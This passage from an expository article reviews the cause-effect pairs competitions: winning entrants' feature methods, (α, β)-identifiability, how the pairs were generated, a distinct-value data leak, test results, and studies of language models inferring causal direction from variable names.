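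- A program that gets every direction right, but assigns non-causal pairs a direction at random with the same confidence, scores 0.83.
- A program that recognises every non-causal pair, but guesses the direction of the causal ones, scores 0.5, the same as pure guessing.

Recognising non-causal pairs therefore earned nothing without some knowledge of direction.

### What the leading entrants built

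Diogo Moitinho de Almeida, who won the first round under the team name ProtoML, generated features automatically. He explained in his chapter of the volume by Guyon and colleagues that he wrote templates with slots for interchangeable parts. One template fits a model that predicts one variable from the other and measures its error. A program fills the slots with every combination of regression method (such as ridge regression, random forest or nearest neighbours) and error measure, runs each combination in both directions and records the differences. A few dozen parts yield thousands of features. Almeida passed them to a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

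The fitting features rest on the idea that if Y is a function of X plus noise, a good fit should be easier to find from X to Y than from Y to X. But Almeida did not choose individual features for their causal meaning. In later experiments he found that 324 features did almost as well as 21,207, though he conceded that even 324 were too many for him to tell which were important.

José Fonollosa, who came second as Jarfo, used 43 features and the same kind of classifier. His most distinctive measure starts from an assumption close to that of the additive-noise method: if X causes Y, the distribution of Y should have much the same shape for every value of X, though its centre may move. To compute the measure, he divided X into up to 19 levels and shifted the distribution of Y at each level to have a mean of zero. He then divided Y into M bins and calculated

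CDS = √[(1/M) × Σ var(p)],

where p is the share of cases in a given bin of Y, var(p) is its variance across the levels of X, and the sum runs over the bins. In the uniform example, every shifted distribution of Y has a width of 1, so apart from sampling error and the coarseness of the levels CDS is zero. In the reverse direction the widths differ, and CDS is positive.

Fonollosa gave the classifier this measure along with others, such as how much the skewness of Y varies with X. The classifier learned from the training pairs how much each should count, so the shape did not have to be exactly constant. He also doubled his training data by swapping the columns of each pair and reversing its label.

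Methods that fit a functional causal model face a dilemma, which Kalainathan, Goudet and colleagues explained in *Discriminant Learning Machines*. If the permitted equations are too general, they fit the data in both directions, but if they are simple enough to fit in only one, real processes may not follow them. A classifier does not require choosing an equation, and it can handle categorical as well as numerical variables, but it needs many labelled pairs that resemble those it will later classify.

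Unlike a causation coefficient, a fitted additive-noise model also predicts what Y would have been in a particular case had X been different. If Y = f(X) + noise and the case has values x and y, then changing X to x′ would have changed Y to y + f(x′) − f(x). The two approaches can be combined, since a classifier can use the output of an additive-noise method as one of its features.

### Identifiability with errors allowed

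Theorists classically call a causal direction identifiable if a functional causal model of the permitted kind fits the joint distribution in one direction but not the other. Under this definition, a whole family of processes is either identifiable or not, and it is not if models fit a non-negligible share of its members in both directions. The definition also assumes that every pair of variables has a causal direction.

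Guyon and colleagues proposed a notion that tolerates errors. A mother distribution is (α, β)-identifiable if some causation coefficient C and some threshold θ > 0 satisfy two conditions:

- among pairs in which X does not cause Y, C exceeds θ with probability at most α;
- among pairs in which X causes Y, C falls below θ with probability at most β.

A mother distribution might draw 90 per cent of its pairs from the uniform example and 10 per cent from the Gaussian one, with X and Y exchanged in half of each. The Gaussian pairs make it non-identifiable by the classical standard. But a coefficient that is correct on the uniform pairs and zero on the Gaussian ones never gives the wrong direction and misses a tenth of the causes, so the distribution is (0, 0.1)-identifiable. If α and β are both zero and every pair is causal, the new notion reduces to the classical one.

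This suits a classifier, for which some error is normal. But (α, β)-identifiability is a property of the mother distribution, so a result for one collection of pairs does not carry over to another. Low error rates can also mislead when causes are rare. Suppose α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, and X causes Y in one pair out of a hundred. Of every 10,000 pairs, the coefficient will pick out 50 of the 100 true causes and up to 495 others, so as few as one in eleven of the pairs it picks out may be true causes. A geneticist screening thousands of gene pairs could face this problem.

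### What to ask about a pair

The 2019 volume has six tutorial chapters and eight selected papers, most of them by entrants, and its contributors disagree about whether the competition was built around the right question. Janzing preferred the two-way question of 2008, in which one variable is sure to cause the other, though he admitted that in practice a causal effect and confounding usually occur together. A program that always reports a hidden common cause may never be wrong, but it is useless unless it also estimates how much of the dependence that cause explains. The claim "X causes Y, without confounding" can be refuted, because it implies that setting X to a value has the same effect on Y as observing that value, and that setting Y does nothing to X. Answers to the two-way question are also easy to score by counting errors. Scoring a large graph is harder, since an organiser must decide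 how much a wrong arrow matters if the influence it represents is weak.

Guyon and her co-authors included confounded and independent pairs because researchers rarely know in advance that a pair is causal. The competition's stated aim was to rank pairs so that experimenters could decide which to investigate first, and a ranking that assumed every pair was causal would serve them badly.

Janzing's argument from refutability counts only against vaguer hypotheses that mix causation with confounding, not against their choice. By his own account, "a common cause explains all of the dependence" is refutable too, since it implies that setting either variable leaves the other unchanged. His better objection was that pure confounding can be impossible to detect. Suppose Z causes both X and Y, and X is an almost perfect copy of Z, such as a good instrument's reading of Z. Then X and Y have almost the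 same joint distribution as Z and Y, and Z does cause Y. A program given only data on X and Y will therefore output that X causes Y, although changing X would not affect Y.

Eberhardt thought even four labels were too few. He noted that the competition treated causation and confounding as alternatives, so a method that does well in it may fail on pairs that have both. This matters because one purpose of such methods is to orient the edges that independence tests leave undirected in larger graphs, where confounding may also be present. Eberhardt and two colleagues had trained a classifier to distinguish six causal structures. On simulated data, it made hardly any errors when each variable had more than ten possible values. But he doubted that anyone knew how closely such simulations resemble data from real applications.

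Unmeasured variables also cause problems for the additive-noise method. Suppose X affects W and W affects Y, both with additive noise, so that W = X + N₁ and Y = W² + N₂. A researcher who has not measured W sees Y = X² + 2XN₁ + N₁² + N₂, where X multiplies the noise N₁. The additive model no longer holds between X and Y, even though X causes Y and nothing confounds them. Eberhardt pointed out that non-linear additive-noise models generally have this problem, and therefore work only with exactly the right set of variables.

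He concluded that the challenge had "failed in an interesting way" because general-purpose machine learning had beaten methods designed for causal discovery, but without yielding insights that researchers could apply elsewhere. He was more impressed by the theory of additive noise, though not yet by its use. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a linear model with non-Gaussian noise, such as the simple one in the uniform example, to orient an arrow that independence tests could not, and then confirmed the direction by experiment.

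## What the cause-effect pairs results show

Entrants in the pairs competitions trained their programs on labelled scatter plots, so what the programs could learn depended on how Guyon's team made and labelled the plots. The first round had 4,050 pairs in each of its training, validation and test sets. About 80 per cent of the pairs were artificial, and the rest came from real data.

### How the organisers made the pairs

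For the artificial pairs, Guyon and colleagues collected 15,552 real variables from machine-learning datasets, so that the individual variables would look realistic even though the relationships were invented. They made a pair in which X causes Y as follows:

1. Take one variable from the pool, transformed by a random function, as X, and another as the noise.
2. Draw a function from a library that includes lines, parabolas, sine curves and logarithms.
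3. Add the noise to X or multiply X by it, either before or after applying the function. The result is Y.
4. Turn some of the variables into whole numbers or categories.

In a confounded pair, X and Y were both computed from a shared third variable, each with its own noise. An independent pair was a causal pair with the values of each variable shuffled separately.

The real pairs included a city's elevation and its temperature, a person's age and wage, and a car's number of cylinders and its fuel consumption. People judged the direction from what they knew about the variables. For example, age affects how much a person sleeps, but sleep does not affect age. Guyon and colleagues acknowledged that ruling out confounding this way is much harder, so some pairs labelled as causal may be partly confounded. They accepted some wrong labels to get a large collection.

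Most of the real pairs came from measurements of gene activity in yeast and the bacterium E. coli, which supplied 4,492 of the 5,098 entries in the organisers' inventory, or 88 per cent. In these pairs, the cause is a transcription factor, which regulates other genes, and the effect is the activity of a gene it regulates. A score on the real pairs may therefore largely reflect how well a method handles gene regulation.

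The organisers had no collection of real confounded pairs, so they generated artificial ones. In each pair, they replaced the lowest X value with the lowest value of a real variable, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, then did the same for Y. Each variable then had a real distribution, but the dependence between the two was still artificial, so the challenge did not test entrants on naturally occurring confounding.

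The artificial confounding was also weaker than the causation. Among continuous variables, the average absolute correlation was 0.35 for causal pairs, 0.16 for confounded pairs and 0.02 for independent ones. A program could therefore partly separate causal pairs from confounded ones by the strength of the correlation alone. Confounding in nature need not be weaker than causation. In the invented network LUCAS, for example, yellow fingers predict cancer almost as well as smoking does.

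### A leak in the data

During the first round, entrants discovered data leakage, an accidental feature of a dataset that reveals the answer. When X caused Y, X had fewer distinct values than Y on average. In the artificial pairs, this happened because many of the real variables used as causes took a limited number of values, while the functions that generated the effects returned continuous ones. For example, age in whole years takes at most 61 values between 20 and 80, but a function of age plus noise can take a different value for every person.

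The real pairs had the same pattern, partly because experimenters often set an input to a few evenly spaced levels, such as doses of 10, 20 and 30 milligrams, and then measure a continuous response. A program could therefore guess the causal direction by counting distinct values, without examining how the two variables were related.

The organisers rebuilt the dataset. They coarsened the variables by amounts drawn from the same distribution for all four labels, and treated the real pairs the same way. They then checked that the number of distinct values had a similar distribution for X and Y under every label. They also gave all numerical variables the same mean and spread, and scrambled the category codes. None of the 313 participants who received the new version reported another leak.

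A test set cannot expose a leak of this kind, because the same regularity is present in the training and test data. The shortcut fails only when the variables are measured differently. If researchers recorded age in days and blood pressure to the nearest ten, age would have more distinct values than blood pressure but would still be the cause. Requiring a causation coefficient to ignore units does not solve the problem, because that rule covers rescaling but not rounding. A high score on labelled pairs is therefore evidence of causal inference only to the extent that someone has ruled out such shortcuts, and nobody can be sure of having found them all. Guyon and colleagues took the lack of further reports as a reason to be confident that no trivial bias remained, but not as evidence that the artificial pairs resembled real ones.

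### Scores on artificial and real pairs

Random guessing would score 0.5, and the organisers' sample program scored 0.571. The table gives the results of the six leading teams on the test set. The last column leaves out the confounded and independent pairs, so it measures only how well a program found the direction of causation.

| Team | All pairs | Artificial pairs | Real pairs | Real pairs, direction only |
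|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoML | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.704 | 0.758 |
| Jarfo | 0.811 | 0.835 | 0.686 | 0.733 |
| HiDLoN | 0.807 | 0.829 | 0.697 | 0.748 |
| FirfiD | 0.800 | 0.822 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Mouse | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.750 |
| Domcastro & Sayani | 0.781 | 0.795 | 0.714 | 0.781 |

ProtoML's scores of 0.84 and 0.70 are based on AUC, although the preface to the 2019 volume calls them accuracies. A score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that the program labelled 70 per cent of the pairs correctly.

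All six teams did worse on the real pairs, and their order changed. Domcastro & Sayani, who came sixth overall, did best of the six. The team borg, eighteenth overall, scored 0.709 on real pairs, slightly more than the overall winner did. Because four-fifths of the test pairs were artificial, the final ranking mostly reflects skill at the organisers' simulations. The leading teams were also weak at separating real causal pairs from confounded pairs made from real variables, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.70.

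The top teams did better than chance. The organisers tested this by repeatedly shuffling the true labels and recalculating the scores of the top 20 teams. On artificial pairs, all 20 teams beat every score obtained with shuffled labels. On real pairs, the top 14 did so when scored on causal direction.

Someone using a causation coefficient to choose experiments needs a threshold, and the organisers calculated how many causes the six leading programs would find at different thresholds. At a threshold that let through 5 per cent of the pairs without the causal relation being tested for, the programs detected between 43 and 54 per cent of the pairs that had it. At 1 per cent, they detected between 19 and 29 per cent. Guyon and colleagues noted that researchers usually aim to detect 80 per cent.

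Even these rates would be useful where causes are common. X caused Y in about a quarter of the competition's pairs, so if a program finds half of those pairs at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about three-quarters of its reports that X causes Y are correct. Most such reports could be wrong where causes are rare, as in the earlier gene-screening example.

### Tests on new data

The second round used new pairs generated the same way. Jarfo's program scored 0.826 on them, so its success had not depended on the particular pairs in the first test set. After the competitions, Alexander Statnikov and Sisi Ma of New York University gave three winning programs a harder test with 3,648 pairs of genes. They simulated the genes' activity with GeneNetWeaver, using the regulatory network of E. coli. They excluded the few pairs in which each gene affected the other, so the AUC measured direction only.

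| Program | Trained on the competition's pairs | Retrained on half of the new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Jarfo | 0.873 | 0.997 |
| ProtoML | 0.809 | 0.991 |
| FirfiD | 0.596 | 0.985 |

FirfiD scored only 0.02 below the winner in the competition, yet it did little better than guessing on the new pairs. The competition score was therefore a poor guide to how well a program would perform on new data. Jarfo's program did well on the new pairs, but they were not very different from its training data, which had included real gene pairs from yeast and E. coli.

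The near-perfect scores after retraining are harder to interpret. They show that a classifier can learn a strong regularity in the simulated pairs from 1,824 examples, but the regularity may be peculiar to the simulator. A transcription factor can also regulate many genes, so if the same factors appeared in both halves of the data, a program might have learned to recognise them by their distributions alone.

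### The Tübingen pairs

The eight pairs of 2008 grew into the Tübingen benchmark, which contained 100 real pairs from 37 datasets when Mooij and colleagues tested several methods on it. As in 2008, the methods only had to decide which of two variables caused the other, and they could assume that there was no confounding, feedback or biased sampling. The additive-noise method was among the best, with an accuracy of 63 ± 10 per cent and an AUC of 0.74 ± 0.05. Mooij and colleagues concluded that some methods could distinguish cause from effect, but that they would need more pairs to show this with statistical significance.

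That AUC is close to the leading entrants' direction-only scores on real pairs, which ranged from 0.73 to 0.78. The pairs were different, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that training on thousands of examples may have brought little advantage on real data. The entrants clearly outperformed earlier methods, which scored around 0.6, but that test set contained mostly artificial pairs.

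A result from David Lopez-Paz and colleagues, which Guyon and colleagues reproduced, is better evidence for learning from examples. Lopez-Paz adjusted artificial training pairs until their scatter plots resembled those in the Tübingen collection, without using the Tübingen labels. On 82 Tübingen pairs, the resulting classifier was right about all of the roughly 30 per cent (about 25 pairs) on which it was most confident, which would be very unlikely by guessing. But some pairs come from the same dataset and are not independent, and causes and effects in the original Tübingen data also differ in their number of distinct values.

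### What agreement with labels can prove

The main objection to the cause-effect pairs competitions is that the training and test pairs came from the same distribution and involved no interventions. The manipulated test sets of 2008, by contrast, required predictions about a changed system. The pairs score measures how well a program's answers match the labels, and a program might match them by learning how the organisers generated their data.

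An analysis of Jarfo's program shows how this could happen. Guyon and colleagues retrained it on a simplified set of pairs and found that three of its measurements did almost as well as all of them together. One was Fonollosa's measure of how much the shape of Y's distribution varies with X. The other two compared the entropies of X and Y, which describe how spread out their distributions are. Guyon and colleagues suspected that entropy worked well because most of the functions in their library were invertible, meaning each output comes from only one input. With a different library, entropy might have been much less informative.

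Labels have some connection with interventions. If altitude causes temperature, moving a thermometer up a mountain will change its reading. A program that correctly labels unfamiliar kinds of pairs therefore predicts which interventions will have an effect, though not how large the effect will be. This argument requires correct labels and unfamiliar kinds of test pairs, but the kinds of pairs in the competition's test set were not unfamiliar.

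Guyon and colleagues raised this objection themselves, asking whether a mother distribution merely moves the problem elsewhere. They replied that pattern recognition routinely assumes a shared distribution, and asked why causal discovery should be different. But they conceded that people who apply a causation coefficient seldom have labelled pairs from their own field, so it must also work on pairs from other mother distributions. This, they wrote, leads towards a "grand-mother distribution" from which the mother distributions are drawn. They also reported that coefficients trained on real pairs did not necessarily work well on artificial ones, and vice versa, and recommended that future benchmarks focus on such shifts in distribution.

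### Simulated graphs that variance gives away

Researchers who test algorithms on larger causal graphs have met a similar leak. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, studied the simulated data that many of them use. Suppose A causes B through the equation B = wA + noise, with the noise independent of A. Then

Var(B) = w² × Var(A) + Var(noise).

If w is greater than 1 or less than −1, B must vary more than A. Common simulations draw the size of w uniformly between 0.5 and 2, so B varies more than A at least two-thirds of the time, and noise often makes B vary more even when w is smaller. Variance therefore tends to increase from causes to effects. In the linear graphs that Reisach and colleagues simulated, the variable at the end of a causal path had a larger variance than the one at its start in more than 94 per cent of cases on average.

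They exploited this with a deliberately simple method, which sorts the variables by variance and then uses regression to select each variable's causes from the variables that come before it in that order. The method matched leading algorithms. When they rescaled all variables to the same variance, those algorithms no longer recovered the correct graph. The order of the variances can also depend on an arbitrary choice of units, since recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000.

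These benchmarks do test inference from data, because an algorithm receives only measurements, but it can infer the answer from an artefact of the simulation. Guyon's team had standardised the numerical variables in the pairs competitions, so sorting by variance would not have worked there. But standardising does not fully solve the problem for larger graphs, because Reisach and colleagues found that the simulations also leave a pattern in the covariances that an algorithm can use.

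### Language models and variable names

A language model can predict which variable in a Tübingen pair is the cause without seeing any measurements. *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024), a survey, describes work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed the best data-based methods on these pairs when given the variables' names. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues published the best-known results of this kind in 2023. Such results are evidence of prior knowledge about the variables rather than of inference from data.

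*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model given the names "altitude" and "temperature" needs only to repeat what encyclopedias state about them. The people who labelled the Tübingen pairs used the same kind of background knowledge, so a high score shows mainly that the model's answers match theirs. Such a model could still help a scientist, but its score does not address the question behind Guyon's competitions, which withheld the variable names.

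A model may also have memorised a benchmark. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, using well-known causal graphs rather than the Tübingen pairs. Given only a dataset's name and list of variables, GPT-4 reproduced every arrow in three small graphs, including Asia, a network about lung disease. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both wrong and missing arrows and equals 1 for a perfect answer, was between 0.36 and 0.49 on three larger graphs and zero on four recently published ones.

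Srivastava and colleagues also found that a method based on a language model had an F1 of 0.93 on the Asia graph but 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. Combining the model's answer with a statistical algorithm raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. Memorization may not explain the whole difference, because the experts who built the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially about it.

Language models seem to recall small, famous graphs best. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reported that gpt-5-nano reproduced the Asia graph almost perfectly, but gave only two of the 15 arrows in another graph. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), four of five large models could name all seven variables of one small benchmark.

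Other tests count against memorisation as the main explanation. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that performance on larger graphs fell sharply when the model received only the variables' names or only their descriptions. *DMCD* (2026) replaced the names in an industrial dataset with neutral symbols, removed the descriptions, and concluded that its model normally relies on the meaning of the descriptions. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) found no association between how recognisable a benchmark was and how much the language model helped, but its audit relied on another model's judgements and was inconclusive. Even if these conclusions are right, using the meaning of a description is different from inferring causes from measurements.

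The term "pairwise causal discovery" can be misleading too, because it can refer to a reading task. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 open models could find causal links stated in a text, rather than recall them or infer them from data. The best average score for detecting the links was 49.57 per cent.

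*Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) came closer to Guyon's task by giving language models simulated measurements along with the variable names. The models judged causal direction less accurately than LiNGAM, a statistical method for linear relationships with non-Gaussian noise. These models date from early 2024 or before, and a current model with access to statistical software might run LiNGAM itself.

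Variable names can affect a language model's answer even when the numbers are sufficient on their own. In an example from *Caliper* (2026), assigning patients a drug raised the share who took it from 18 to 59 per cent, while the share with freckles went from 30 to 29 per cent. The question was whether taking the drug increases the chance of freckles, and the numbers suggest it does not. Qwen2.5-14B answered no with a confidence of 0.995, but when symbols replaced the names, it answered yes with a confidence of 0.527. *Caliper* presents this example because of its large fall in confidence, so the example does not show how often such reversals occur.
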